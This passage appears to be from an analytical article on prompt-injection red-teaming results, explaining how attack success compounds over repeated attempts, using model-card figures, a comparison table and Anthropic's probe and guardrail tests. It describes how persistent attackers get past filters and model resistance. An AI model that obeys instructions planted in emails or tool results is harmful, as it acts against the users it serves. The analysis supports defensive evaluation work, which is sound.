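With more than one attempt, this is lower than the simple formula predicts unless every scenario has the same *pᵢ*. Extra attempts add little in scenarios the attacker has probably already won, and may also add little in very hard ones.

A simple example fits the Opus 4.5 figures well. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios, and no attempt can succeed in the other 37%. The success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

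That doesn't mean 37% of the scenarios are safe, because a hundred attempts are too few to tell a scenario that never fails from one that fails very rarely. If each attempt in those scenarios had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the three figures would hardly change, but the overall success rate would reach about 86% after 10,000 attempts.

Results for individual scenarios support this explanation. In July's tests of Opus 5 with a graphical interface, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If that rate had been the same everywhere, at least one attempt should have succeeded in about nine scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, a weakness that the average obscured, as with AIR. The success rate there was about 7.6% per attempt, so an attacker with ten tries would have had a better than even chance of succeeding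 at least once.

The attempts may also resemble each other. If a model resists one trick, it will probably resist the same trick in slightly different words, so the second attempt adds less to the attacker's chance of success than an independent one would. But if the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts become more likely to work than the first.

The gap is smaller for some newer models, partly because fifteen attempts are too few for a large gap to develop. Every row of the table except the first uses Gray Swan's newer benchmark.

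| Model and date of card | One attempt | Several attempts, as reported | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

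The last column is approximate because the one-attempt rates are rounded. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The safeguards also sent some requests to an older model in the September test, but Anthropic found that this didn't make the attacks on this benchmark more successful, so the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely cause.

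An attacker can try many targets instead of retrying one. Anthropic points out that someone can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the results are independent. The 0.1% comes from attacks chosen for their strength, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often, but sending more of them costs very little.

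Filters make each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who keeps trying can still get through. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The probes cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. By contrast, a guardrail made of ordinary code that forbids payments to new accounts will block every such request, however many times the attacker tries. If the code permits those payments, the model's own resistance is the only protection left, and each further attempt may succeed.

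A failed attack on a C program often crashes it, which someone is likely to notice. An agent that ignores a planted instruction finishes the user's task, and unless the defender records the attempt, the attacker can send another email the next day. Failed attempts still carry some risk for the attacker because repetition makes detection more likely, as Anthropic notes.
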